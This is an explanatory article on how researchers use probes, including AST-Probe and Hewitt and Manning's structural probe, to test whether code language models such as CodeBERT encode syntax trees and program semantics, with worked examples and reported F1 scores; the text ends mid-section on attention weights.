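# Probing code models for syntax trees and program semantics

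## What does it mean to find a syntax tree or an execution inside a language model?

A code model is a language model trained wholly or largely on program text. It usually learns by predicting missing or upcoming pieces of text, without being given a grammar or an interpreter. Whether its internal numbers come to represent a program's grammatical structure, or its behaviour when run, as a by-product of this training is an open question. Much of the evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers or regressors that researchers train on those numbers to predict a chosen property of the program. A successful probe shows that the numbers carry some information about the property. Further evidence is needed to show that this information is organised in a useful way inside the model, and still more to show that it affects what the model writes.

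### From program text to hidden states

A language model operates on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. In code, a token might be `while`, `+` or half of a long variable name. The model maps each token to a vector, adds information about the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

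Almost all current language models use the transformer architecture, in which each layer has two stages. In the attention stage, the layer computes a set of weights for each token over the tokens available to it, then adds a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens to the token's own vector. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately, and the layer adds this result too. Because each layer adds to the vectors instead of replacing them, information accumulates from layer to layer. The vector for `x` starts out the same in every program, apart from its position, but by the upper layers it also depends on the surrounding code.

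The vector that a model computes for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, write the computation as

H^ℓ = Transformer_ℓ(H^(ℓ−1)), for ℓ = 1, …, L

where L is the number of layers and H^ℓ is the row of hidden states at layer ℓ, one for each token. In the models they probe, a hidden state consists of 768 numbers and most models have 12 layers. A snippet of 50 tokens therefore produces 600 hidden states, or about 460,000 numbers, none of which comes with an explanation attached. (Where a model's vocabulary splits a variable name into pieces, they average the vectors of the pieces, so that each code token has one vector.)

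Code models differ in which tokens attention can reach. CodeBERT, which appears in many probing studies, is an encoder whose attention runs in both directions, so a token's hidden state can depend on everything before and after it. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained the 125-million-parameter model on functions from GitHub in six programming languages, about 2.1 million with documentation and 6.4 million without. One training task was to fill in masked tokens, which made up 15 percent of the total. The other was to tell original tokens from plausible substitutes. Feng and colleagues also report a "probing" experiment, in which the model fills in masked tokens without further training or a separate classifier. This report uses the word in a different sense.

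A decoder predicts each token by attending only to the tokens before it. GPT models have this design, which now dominates the field according to *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026). In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) probe a 350-million-parameter decoder that they trained from scratch on small synthetic programs. Encoder-decoder models such as CodeT5 combine the two designs, and Hernández López and colleagues probe only CodeT5's encoder.

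### Two expressions, two trees

An abstract syntax tree (AST) is the tree of nested constructs that a parser builds from a program. The trees below represent two short expressions, with simplified labels.

```
       a*b+c                       a+b*c

        sum                         sum
      /  |  \                     /  |  \
 product +   c                   a   + product
  / | \                                 / | \
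 a  *  b                               b  *  c
```

Both expressions contain the same five tokens and differ only in the order of the operators. Multiplication binds more tightly than addition, so `b` is grouped with `a` in the left-hand tree and with `c` in the right-hand one. With a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, the left expression gives 10 and the right one gives 14. A list of which tokens occur would not distinguish the two expressions. Neither would an ordered list of token types that recorded only "name" and "operator", because both expressions follow the pattern name, operator, name, operator, name.

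The tokens are the leaves of these trees. The inner nodes have labels that don't appear in the text, so an AST is harder for a probe to recover than an unlabeled grouping of words. Compiler textbooks often draw the tree differently, with `+` as the inner node and the punctuation left out. Probing studies use trees that include every token, because each hidden state belongs to a token. *AST-Probe* gets its trees from the parser Tree-sitter, which builds concrete syntax trees with a node for every token, including commas and parentheses. GNU's *Tree-sitter Language Grammar*, for example, draws `1 + 2` as an expression with three children, one of which is the operator. The probing literature still calls such trees ASTs.

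Where a probe can find this structure depends on whether the model is an encoder or a decoder. In `a+b-c`, `a+b` forms a unit, but in `a+b*c` it does not. A decoder computes the same hidden state at `b` in both cases, because the text up to that point is identical and the decoder cannot attend to later tokens. Only the hidden states of later tokens can reflect the difference. An encoder can attend to later tokens, so its hidden state at `b` can already reflect it.

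### Running a program by hand

Syntax concerns how a program is built, and semantics what it does. Programming-language theory has several ways to define the latter exactly. Jin and Rinard use small-step semantics, which specifies how each single operation changes the program state, that is, the values that execution has produced so far. The sequence of states that an execution passes through is its trace. Here is the trace of a three-line program on the input x = 3, with one step per line:

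| Line executed | x | y | Sign of x | Sign of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (input) | 3 | no value yet | + | no value yet |
| `y = x * -2` | 3 | −6 | + | − |
| `x = x * y` | −18 | −6 | − | − |
| `y = x + y` | −18 | −24 | − | − |

A different input gives a different trace, and on this account the formal meaning of the program is the collection of all its traces. None of the intermediate values appear in the program text. Programs with different trees can also compute the same values. For example, changing the first line to `y = -x - x` would change the AST without changing the values in the table. A probe for the tree therefore tests for something different from a probe for the program state.

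The last two columns show an abstract interpretation, which runs a program on simplified values instead of the real ones. The simplified result may be vague, but it is never wrong about the real one. Jin and Rinard give the example of replacing each integer by its sign. The signs are enough for multiplication, since a positive number times a negative one is always negative, but they are not always enough for addition. If the same program starts from a negative x, then after two lines x is negative and y is positive, so the sign of their sum depends on their sizes. The input −1 ends with y = 0, and the input −3 ends with y = −12. An interpretation that tracks only signs must record "unknown" for that sum to stay correct.

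A full program state can be large, and a probe that predicted all of it would need many parameters and a lot of data. Jin and Rinard study programs that steer a robot around a grid, and they train their probes to predict a few features of the robot's situation rather than the entire grid. They use abstract interpretation to describe precisely how those features relate to the full state.

### What a probe is

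*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of probing in natural language processing, defines the method in terms of a trained model f and a probe g. The model turns an input x into a representation f_ℓ(x) at layer ℓ, and the probe predicts a property z from that representation. Researchers train g on examples with known values of z and measure its accuracy on other examples. They keep f's parameters frozen throughout, so whatever the probe extracts was already computable from the representation.

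Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, ran one of the early studies of this type on code. In one of their tasks, the probe predicts which of 20 kinds of AST node a piece of Java code belongs to. Their probe is linear. It multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant for each label,

scores = W h + b

and the label with the highest score is the prediction. For 768 numbers and 20 labels this takes 15,380 parameters, a tiny count beside CodeBERT's 125 million. Karmakar and Robbes chose this form deliberately: a classifier with no hidden units of its own has to rely heavily on what the model's vectors already offer.

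A multi-layer probe, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), puts one or more layers of non-linear units between the hidden state and the scores. It can detect properties that no weighted sum captures, but it may be computing those properties itself. Suppose that one number in the hidden state is +1 or −1 according to the sign of x, and another does the same for y. A linear probe can read either sign, but it cannot predict the sign of x times y, because the product is positive when the two signs agree, and no straight line separates the cases where they agree from the cases where they differ. An MLP with one hidden layer can predict it, but the probe does the multiplication, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the model also computed the product.

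Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the aim of a probe as measuring how easily a property can be decoded, and warns that larger probes may learn the task themselves, which is a reason to prefer small ones. Belinkov describes the opposite argument, made by Pimentel and colleagues, that if the question is how much information the hidden states hold about a property, the most powerful probe available gives the best estimate, since a weak one will miss some of it. The two sides are measuring different quantities. Jin and Rinard train a linear probe and MLPs with one and two layers on the same hidden states, which at least shows how much the result depends on the choice of probe.

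### Labels at no cost

Probing requires examples with known answers, which are much easier to get for code than for English. Belinkov points out that work on natural language depends on existing annotated datasets, which are often limited to English and to certain properties. People have to label the structure of each sentence by hand, and they can disagree. A program in a language such as Python has a definite parse, and a parser finds it in milliseconds. Hernández López and colleagues could therefore extract trees for 20,000 training snippets in each of three languages without human annotators. Karmakar and Robbes obtained their labels from standard code-analysis tools. Labels for semantics can come from running the code. Jin and Rinard execute the programs that their model generates and record the state after every operation, so the labels are exact even for new programs.

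The advantage is smaller for ordinary software than for a toy language. A function cut from its repository is often hard to run, though easy to parse, because it may need libraries, files and inputs that the snippet does not include.

The labels need no manual annotation because a short, mechanical procedure computes them from the text. The tokens determine the syntax tree, and the program and its input determine the execution trace. Any hidden states from which the text and input could be reconstructed therefore already contain the tree and the trace in the information-theoretic sense, whatever the model has learned. So it matters what a probing result is meant to show.

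### Decodable, accessible, used

Belinkov complains that probing papers often use words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them precisely. Papers on code models do the same with "encode", "know" and "understand", using them interchangeably for at least three separate claims.

The weakest claim is that a property is decodable, meaning that some probe can predict it from the hidden states. This requires little of the model. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes extracted a significant amount of information even from networks with random weights. Karmakar and Robbes had a similarly puzzling result on their node-labelling task, where guessing gives 5 percent. A probe on CodeBERT reached 89.45 percent, and a probe on BERT, which has the same general design but was trained on English, reached 89.90. They suspect that the code models encoded these properties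 less effectively than expected, not that BERT has a competitive grasp of code. The task may also be too easy, since a token like `while` largely reveals the kind of node it belongs to. Either way, we can learn little from the 89 percent alone about what CodeBERT gained from its training on code.

A stronger claim is that the model represents the property in an accessible form, so that a simple probe can extract it without doing much of the computation itself. To support this claim, the probe should do better on the trained model than on an untrained copy, and better on the real property than on arbitrary labels that it could only memorise (the idea behind control tasks). The claim is always relative to a type of probe, which makes failures hard to interpret. Karmakar and Robbes's linear probe reached at most 46.7 percent on cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through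 a piece of code, and they proposed trying an MLP next rather than concluding that the information was missing.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the property, meaning that its output depends on it. Probe accuracy cannot establish this, however high it is, because the probe is trained after the model and plays no part in its predictions. Researchers have to intervene, for example by taking a model that correctly evaluates `a+b*c` to 14 for the values above and editing its hidden states until a probe recovers the tree of `(a+b)*c` instead. If the answer changed to 20 and unrelated outputs stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the model uses the tree. If the answer stayed at 14, the probe had probably found a copy of the information that later layers do not use.

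This last possibility does occur, at least in natural language. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so tracking it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the hidden states. He also reports that Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's hidden states and then checked how well it predicted words. Removing a property that a probe had predicted well did not always make the model's word predictions much worse.

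## How does a structural probe turn hidden states into a tree?

The probes described so far give each token a label, such as the kind of AST node it belongs to. Giving every possible tree its own label would not work, because 20 tokens can form more than 1.7 billion different binary trees. A structural probe instead predicts a set of numbers from the geometry of the hidden states, and a fixed procedure turns those numbers into a tree. The method comes from research on English and had to be adapted to produce ASTs.

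### Distances between words

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for dependency trees, whose nodes are the words of a sentence, each linked to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's plain-language account, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is one link away from "was", while "store" is four links away, although it is right next to "was" in the sentence. The number of links between every pair of words determines the tree, because the pairs at distance 1 are exactly the linked ones.

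The probe is a single matrix B, which multiplies each hidden state h. Hewitt and Manning look for a B such that

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ d_T(i, j)

where d_T(i, j) is the number of links between words i and j, and the left-hand side is the squared distance between their transformed vectors. The matrix is necessary because a hidden state holds much besides syntax, so distances between whole hidden states may say little about the tree. B can ignore some directions and stretch others, but the same B has to work for every sentence. Training adjusts it to minimise

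Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

where s runs over the training sentences and |s| is the number of words in s. If two words are four links apart and the probe puts them at a squared distance of 3.5, the pair adds 0.5 to the inner sum. Dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical reason. Take a word with three others attached to it. Each attached word is one link from the centre and two links from the other two. With ordinary distances, the centre would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair of attached words, which is impossible for three different points. With squared distances, the three words can sit one unit from the centre in perpendicular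 directions, so that each pair is √2 apart, which squares to 2. Coenen and colleagues prove that the same construction fits any tree with n nodes exactly into n − 1 dimensions, by making each link a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. The trees they found in BERT only roughly match this ideal. The average squared length of a link, which should be 1, ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation.

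Hewitt and Manning train a second matrix, B, to determine which of two linked words depends on the other, since distances don't show this. They train it so that the squared length ‖Bh_i‖² approximates the depth of word i, which is the number of links between it and the root. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent. The loss has the same form as the one for distances, with one term for each word instead of each pair.

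Hewitt and Manning turn the predicted distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Linking only the pairs at a distance of exactly 1 would fail because predicted distances are never exact. Kruskal's algorithm can find the minimum spanning tree by going through the pairs from closest to farthest and linking each pair unless earlier links already connect them. Suppose the true tree is a chain x–y–z and the probe predicts 0.8 for x and y, 1.3 for y and z, and 1.9 for x and z. The algorithm links the first two pairs and skips the third, so it finds the right tree even though all three predictions are off.

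Hewitt and Manning extracted trees from BERT-large for English newspaper text, and 82.5 percent of the links were correct. Linking each word to the next gave 48.9 percent. Their best baseline, an untrained recurrent layer on top of context-free word vectors, reached 59.8 percent. Increasing B's output beyond 64 or 128 dimensions brought no gain.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* that structural probes tend to link words that are close together in the text, a weakness that averages like these don't show. In simple test sentences, a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell as sentence structures got deeper, and for very deep structures the probes did about as well as untransformed hidden states. Their experiments were on English, but I expect code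 to be at least as demanding, since a loop's header and last statement can be dozens of tokens apart.

### Why path lengths are not enough for an AST

In a dependency tree, every node has a hidden state. In an AST, only the leaves do. For the expression `a*b+c`, whose tree has a `product` node inside a `sum` node, the number of links between each pair of tokens is:

| | `a` | `*` | `b` | `+` | `c` |
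|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| `*` | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| `b` | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| `+` | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| `c` | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

For `a+b*c` it is:

| | `a` | `+` | `b` | `*` | `c` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `+` | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `b` | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| `*` | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| `c` | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The distances reflect the grouping, since `b` is closer to `a` in the first table and closer to `c` in the second. But no two tokens are at distance 1, because every path between them runs through at least one inner node, so the rule for finding neighbours yields none. A minimum spanning tree would link the tokens directly to each other, which an AST never does, and for `a*b+c` there are 18 equally short trees.

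A better procedure could recover the grouping from these tables, but not the labels. The expression `a*b<c` has the same table as `a*b+c`, although its top node is a comparison rather than an addition. Some nodes don't affect the distances at all. For example, if a statement node wraps the entire expression, no path between two tokens passes through it.

In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022) nevertheless trained Hewitt and Manning's probe on the path lengths between AST leaves. They reported how well the predicted distances correlated with the true ones, and built trees with a different method, described below.

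### One number for each gap

Inner nodes have no hidden states of their own, so *AST-Probe* assigns each one to a gap between neighbouring tokens. Hernández López and colleagues adapted the idea from *Straight to the Tree* (Shen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), which used it to build a parser for English and Chinese. A binary tree, in which every inner node has exactly two children, has n − 1 inner nodes over n tokens, one for each gap. Each inner node belongs to the gap where its left half ends and its right half begins, and is the lowest common ancestor of the two tokens on either side. A probe that predicts something about every gap therefore covers every inner node.

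ASTs are rarely binary, so the first step is to make them so. When a node has more than two children, the procedure splits off the first child and puts the rest under a new node with the empty label ∅, repeating this as often as necessary. This is called right binarisation, because the extra nodes pile up on the right. The two expressions become:

```
        a*b+c                        a+b*c

         sum                          sum
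        /   \                        /   \
  product     ∅                     a     ∅
   /  \      / \                         / \
  a    ∅    +   c                       +  product
      / \                                   /  \
     *   b                                 b    ∅

/ \

*   c
```

Nodes with a single child need separate treatment. If the child is another inner node, the procedure merges the two nodes and joins their labels. If the child is a token, the procedure deletes the parent and attaches the parent's label to the token. Hernández López and colleagues illustrate both cases with a block containing `selected = element` and then `break`. The nodes `expression_statement` and `assignment` merge into one, and the token `break` receives the label `break_statement`.

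The second step turns the binary tree into three vectors. The vector d has one number for each gap, which is the height of the inner node that belongs to it. Tokens have height 0, and an inner node is one higher than the taller of its two children. The vector c lists the labels of the same inner nodes, and u lists the labels attached to single tokens. For `a*b+c`:

| Gap | `a` , `*` | `*` , `b` | `b` , `+` | `+` , `c` |
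|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| c | product | ∅ | sum | ∅ |

and for `a+b*c`:

| Gap | `a` , `+` | `+` , `b` | `b` , `*` | `*` , `c` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| c | sum | ∅ | product | ∅ |

Neither expression has a node above a single token, so all five labels in u are empty for both. For the block with `break`, d is (2, 1, 3), c is (expression_statement-assignment, ∅, block), and u is (∅, ∅, ∅, break_statement).

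To rebuild a tree, the procedure splits the tokens at the gap with the largest number, gives the new node that gap's label, and repeats this on each part. For `a*b+c`, the largest number in (2, 1, 3, 1) is the 3 between `b` and `+`, so the first split gives `a*b` and `+c` under a node labelled `sum`. In the left part, with (2, 1), the 2 separates `a` from `*b` under `product`, and the 1 separates `*` from `b` under ∅. The right part has one gap, which separates `+` from `c`, also under ∅. Finally, the procedure removes the ∅ nodes and attaches their children to the nodes above. `product` then has the children `a`, `*` and `b`, and `sum` has `product`, `+` and `c`, as in the original AST. Since the conversion works in both directions, predicting the three vectors correctly amounts to predicting the whole AST, as *DeepCodeProbe* (2024) points out.

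Rebuilding the tree only requires comparing the numbers, so (20, 10, 30, 10) would give the same tree. Shen and colleagues use the term "syntactic distances" for any numbers ranked in the same order as the heights. Other authors use it for path length, as *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) does when describing Hewitt and Manning's distances. *CoHalLo* (2025), which uses a probe of this kind to locate hallucinated code, instead defines d by how far each node lies below the root, so the first split is at the smallest number.

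The vector d alone does not identify an AST. The tuple `(a,b)` also has five tokens, all of them children of one node, and right binarisation gives it d = (4, 3, 2, 1), the same as `a+b*c`. Only the labels c distinguish them, with (tuple, ∅, ∅, ∅) for `(a,b)` and (sum, ∅, product, ∅) for `a+b*c`. Any flat list gets decreasing values like these, although its elements have no ranking in the AST. If the probe misorders the last three gaps in the tuple, the error disappears when the ∅ nodes are removed. But the first gap must have the largest value, or the `tuple` node will cover only some of its tokens.

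### From hidden states to the three vectors

*AST-Probe* predicts d, c and u from the hidden states of one layer. Like Hewitt and Manning's probe, it has a matrix B, which in most of the experiments reduces each hidden state from 768 numbers to 128. Hernández López and colleagues add the requirement that the rows of B be perpendicular to each other and have length 1. B then performs an orthogonal projection, which keeps one part of the hidden-state space, called the syntactic subspace, and discards the rest.

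Restricting the probe to an orthogonal projection makes a positive result more informative. The projection discards some directions and leaves the rest at their original scale, so it never moves vectors farther apart. Distances in the remaining directions must therefore reflect the tree without any rescaling. An arbitrary matrix could magnify a direction in which the hidden states barely differ until that direction dominates the distances.

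Number the tokens from 0, so that gap i lies between tokens i − 1 and i, and write Δ_i = Bh_{i−1} − Bh_i for the difference between their projected vectors. The probe makes three predictions:

- The number for gap i is d̂_i = ‖Δ_i‖², the squared distance between the two neighbours.
- The label for gap i is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with Δ_i. The probe learns one such vector for each label that occurs in c.
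- The label for token i is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with Bh_i, from a second set of learned vectors for the labels in u.

The length of the same difference vector therefore gives the height of an inner node, and its direction mostly determines the label. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* describes an earlier proposal for natural language, by Chi and colleagues, that the difference between two projected word vectors encodes the grammatical relation between the words, such as that of an adjective to its noun. For a snippet of 50 tokens, *AST-Probe* needs 49 differences, whereas Hewitt and Manning's probe has to fit 1,225 pairwise distances.

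Training minimises a sum of four terms, L = L_d + L_c + L_u + λ‖BBᵀ − I‖². The first is a ranking loss:

L_d = Σ_{i<j} max(0, 1 − sign(t_i − t_j)(d̂_i − d̂_j))

where t_i is the true height for gap i. A pair of gaps adds nothing if the predictions are in the right order and differ by at least 1. Suppose that the probe predicts (2.0, 0.5, 1.8, 0.6) for `a*b+c`, where the true heights are (2, 1, 3, 1). The third number should be the largest but falls short of the first by 0.2, so this pair adds 1.2. Four other pairs are in the right order by a margin of more than 1 and add nothing. The second and fourth gaps have equal heights, so their pair adds a constant 1, which has no effect on training.

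Shen and colleagues prefer the ranking loss to the more obvious squared error because squared error can penalize a prediction that produces the correct tree. For example, a prediction of (20, 10, 30, 10) gives a perfect tree but has a squared error of 1,215. The ranking loss is still stricter than necessary. For instance, it requires the fourth gap to rank below the first, although the first split puts them in different halves and the rebuilding never compares them.

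L_c and L_u are standard classification losses. For each gap, the probe turns the dot products into probabilities and pays the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label:

L_c = −Σ_i log( exp(Δ_i · v_{c_i}) / Σ_v exp(Δ_i · v) )

Here v_{c_i} is the vector of the correct label, and the denominator sums over the vectors of all labels. A probability of 0.8 for the correct label gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. L_u has the same form, with Bh_i in place of Δ_i.

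The last term keeps the projection close to orthogonal. BBᵀ is the table of dot products between the rows of B, and it equals the identity matrix I when the rows are perpendicular and have length 1. The penalty adds up the squared deviations from I and multiplies the sum by λ, which Hernández López and colleagues set to 5. They call this a high value, but a penalty discourages deviations without ruling them out, so the trained projection is only approximately orthogonal.

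The size of the probe follows from these parts. B has 768 × 128 = 98,304 parameters, and each label vector adds 128, for a total of

98,304 + 128(|C| + |U|)

where |C| and |U| are the numbers of different labels in c and u. If there were 100 labels in all, the total would be 111,104. Merged labels such as `expression_statement-assignment` count separately, so the total depends on which combinations occur in the data. Even without any labels, the probe has more than six times as many parameters as Karmakar and Robbes's linear probe for node types, and whether it is small enough to rule out that it learns to parse by itself is a matter for control experiments.

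The study probes only encoders, which suit the probe's design. The probe would make unavoidable mistakes on a decoder because a decoder's hidden states cannot reflect later tokens. For example, the gap between `(` and `a` should get the label `tuple` in `(a,b)` but a different label in `(a)`, where the parentheses only enclose an expression. The decoder's hidden states for `(` and `a` are the same in both cases, so the probe would get one of them wrong.

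### Scoring a wrong tree

Hernández López and colleagues compare the predicted tree with the true tree constituent by constituent, a measure from parsing research, because requiring whole trees to match exactly would be too strict for snippets with dozens of nodes. A constituent is an inner node's label together with the first and last token that the node covers. A predicted constituent counts as correct only if the true tree contains one with the same label and the same first and last token.

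Their example is the block with `selected = element` and `break`. The true tree has four constituents, and the prediction has three:

| True constituent | Tokens covered | Predicted constituent | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| block | `selected` to `break` | block | yes |
| expression_statement | `selected` to `element` | expression_statement | yes |
| assignment | `selected` to `element` | augmented_assignment | no |
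| break_statement | `break` | (none) | – |

Precision is the share of predicted constituents that are correct, here 2/3. Recall is the share of true constituents that the prediction contains, here 2/4. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 4/7, or about 0.57. The probe got every split right but two labels wrong, one in c and one in u.

Mistakes in d can lower F1 far more. For the same prediction, (2.0, 0.5, 1.8, 0.6) for `a*b+c`, the largest number is at the first gap. Even if the probe gets all the labels right, the procedure first splits `a` from the other tokens, labels the node covering all five tokens `product`, and makes `*b+c` a `sum`. In the true tree, a `sum` covers all five tokens and a `product` covers the first three. No constituent matches, so F1 is 0, because the third number is 0.2 lower than the first. The rebuilding procedure does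 not use the grammar, so it can output `*b+c` as a sum even though no parser would accept it as one.

The encoding itself does not prevent high scores. Shen and colleagues trained a large recurrent network to predict the same kind of vectors for English news sentences, and their parser reached an F1 of 0.918. On code, Hernández López and colleagues' best F1 scores with *AST-Probe* ranged from about 0.72 to 0.82 across programming languages.

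### Trees without a trained probe

Wan and colleagues also build trees by splitting at the largest syntactic distance, but they compute the distances directly from the model, without a matrix B or training on parsed code. In one version, the distance between two neighbouring tokens is the ordinary distance between their full hidden states. In another, it is how much their attention weights differ, on the assumption that tokens in the same construct have similar attention weights. They tried several such measures across the layers and attention heads of CodeBERT and the related GraphCodeBERT, and reported the best result.

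Wan and colleagues noticed that ASTs lean to the right, like the tree of `a+b*c` above. A rule that ignores the code and always splits off the first token scored 26.4 on their measure of similarity to the true trees, against 16.9 for random splits. Both scored well below the two models. They then added a term to the distances to tilt every tree to the right, and overall scores rose by up to 5 points. They concluded that the models had not fully captured this tendency.

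This method outputs an unlabelled binary tree, which leads to the first of two objections from Hernández López and colleagues. Wan and colleagues compare these binary trees with complete ASTs, which are a different kind of tree. Any binary tree over the tokens of `a*b+c` has four inner nodes and the AST has two, so even the best possible prediction contains nodes with no counterpart. The measure is also partly random, because it represents each inner node by two of the tokens below it and picks one of them at random when there are several candidates. I find this objection convincing. The scores can rank methods, but they do not show how much of an AST a model encodes.

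The second objection is that Wan and colleagues use all the dimensions of the hidden states, many of which have little to do with syntax. They got their best trees from attention weights and concluded that attention is the better source. Hernández López and colleagues suspect that the hidden states did worse only because nobody had first projected out the irrelevant information. This is plausible, since the projection is the main thing *AST-Probe* adds, but they did not test it by running both methods on the same trees with the same measure.

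The simpler method has the advantage of much less room to learn the grammar itself. *AST-Probe* trains on parsed code, so some of its success could come from what it learned in training. Wan and colleagues' method uses true trees only to choose among layers, heads and distance measures.

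## How much of the syntax tree do probes recover from code models?

On Python functions, *AST-Probe* recovers about 75 percent of a syntax tree's constituents from the hidden states of the best code models, and about 70 percent from those of a model trained on English prose. The result for code models is the most direct evidence that they encode syntax, but because the English model scores nearly as high, it is hard to say how much of that syntax comes from training on code. The same problem affects the simpler probing tasks that other groups ran in the same years.

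### Whole trees from five encoders

Hernández López and colleagues drew their data from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions from GitHub. For each language (Python, JavaScript and Go), they used 20,000 functions for training, 2,000 for validation and 4,000 for testing. Besides CodeBERT and CodeT5, they probed GraphCodeBERT, which was also trained on the flow of data between variables; CodeBERTa, a smaller code model with six layers instead of twelve; and RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT trained on English text. They trained a separate probe for every layer of every model and reported the layer with the best F1.

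Two baselines show how far the probe gets without trained layers. One uses CodeBERT's initial token vectors, which carry no information about the surrounding code. The other passes those vectors through layers with random weights, so that each token's vector does depend on its context, but in an arbitrary way. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the hidden states | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
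| GraphCodeBERT | 0.755 | 0.720 | 0.822 |
| CodeBERT | 0.751 | 0.719 | 0.813 |
| CodeT5 | 0.702 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| RoBERTa (English text) | 0.684 | 0.658 | 0.765 |
| CodeBERTa | 0.668 | 0.646 | 0.785 |
| CodeBERT with random layers | 0.371 | 0.364 | 0.469 |
| CodeBERT's initial token vectors | 0.357 | 0.366 | 0.459 |

Every trained model beats both baselines by a wide margin, and Hernández López and colleagues conclude that the probe cannot learn to parse from just any informative vectors. The baselines still get a good deal right because a token such as `return` or `for` reveals much about the constituent it opens, and the probe can learn such regularities from 20,000 parsed functions.

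Go has the highest scores, but its baselines are higher too. GraphCodeBERT beats the better baseline by 0.35 in Go and JavaScript, and by 0.38 in Python. Go's trees therefore seem easier to guess, and there is no sign that the models represent them better.

The baselines also tend to predict too many constituents. With random layers, recall on Python is 0.42 and precision is 0.34, so the predicted trees contain roughly a fifth more constituents than the true ones. The probe adds an extra constituent whenever it gives a real label to a gap that should have the empty label ∅. For GraphCodeBERT, recall (0.76) and precision (0.75) are almost equal, so its predicted trees have about the right number of constituents.

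It is unknown what the remaining quarter consists of. Hernández López and colleagues leave a breakdown by type of constituent to future work, and F1 gives a two-token call the same weight as a loop that spans the whole function. Since a tree has many more small constituents than large ones, a probe could reach 0.75 while getting much of the large-scale nesting wrong. Structural probes for English did worst on distant words and deep structures, so it is worth checking whether probes for code have the same weakness.

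### What the English model's score implies

CodeBERT has the same design and size as RoBERTa, so comparing the two mostly isolates the effect of training on code. CodeBERT scores 0.07 higher in Python, 0.06 higher in JavaScript and 0.05 higher in Go. In all three languages, RoBERTa's gain over the better baseline is more than four fifths of CodeBERT's. RoBERTa also beats CodeBERTa, which was trained on code, in Python and JavaScript, though this may be because CodeBERTa is smaller.

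If anything, the comparison favours CodeBERT, because its training data came from CodeSearchNet and may include some of the test functions. RoBERTa's training data may also include a little code. Hernández López and colleagues list it as a corpus of books and the English Wikipedia, whose programming articles contain code samples. These samples are unlikely to account for most of RoBERTa's score.

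A more likely explanation is that English and code share some of the features a probe needs. English prose has brackets, commas, colons and lists, and a model that fills in missing words has to represent what surrounds each one. Hidden states that reliably record a token's surroundings give a trained probe plenty of information, even if the model has never learned what a `for` loop is. An ablation in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) fits this explanation. Masking punctuation in the input code made the probes worse on almost every task, whereas masking keywords or renaming identifiers had little effect on most of them.

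The RoBERTa result means that a high F1 is not enough to show that CodeBERT learned the syntax tree from training on code. Training on code is needed to explain only 0.05 to 0.07 of CodeBERT's score, although CodeBERT leads the baselines by 0.35 or more in Python and JavaScript. The result also doesn't show that CodeBERT learned its syntax from English, because two models can reach similar scores in different ways, and CodeBERT could have learned about brackets from the millions of functions in its training data.

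### How much of the hidden state the tree needs

The scores above come from a syntactic subspace of 128 dimensions. Hernández López and colleagues also varied its size in powers of two, from 8 to 512, at each model's best layer. For all models and languages, F1 was highest at 64 or 128 dimensions, which is 8 to 17 percent of the 768 available.

Small subspaces can't represent all the distinctions in the tree. Large ones do worse for a reason specific to this probe. As the number of dimensions approaches 768, the orthogonal projection turns into a rotation, which leaves all distances unchanged. The probe then compares whole hidden states, and differences unrelated to syntax, such as the meaning of a variable name, outweigh the syntactic ones.

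Hernández López and colleagues infer that the models devote only a small part of their hidden states to syntax, but the experiment measures how many dimensions this probe needs. The hidden states may hold further copies of the same information elsewhere, or store other information in the same 128 dimensions. The decline at large sizes does support their objection to Wan and colleagues' use of full hidden states.

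### Trees in the attention weights

Wan and colleagues also examined attention in a way that requires no tree-building. Two tokens count as related if they have the same parent in the AST and are not neighbours in the text. For each attention head (one of several sets of attention weights that a layer computes in parallel), Wan and colleagues take all pairs of tokens whose weight exceeds a threshold and calculate

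share of related pairs = related pairs above the threshold / all pairs above the threshold

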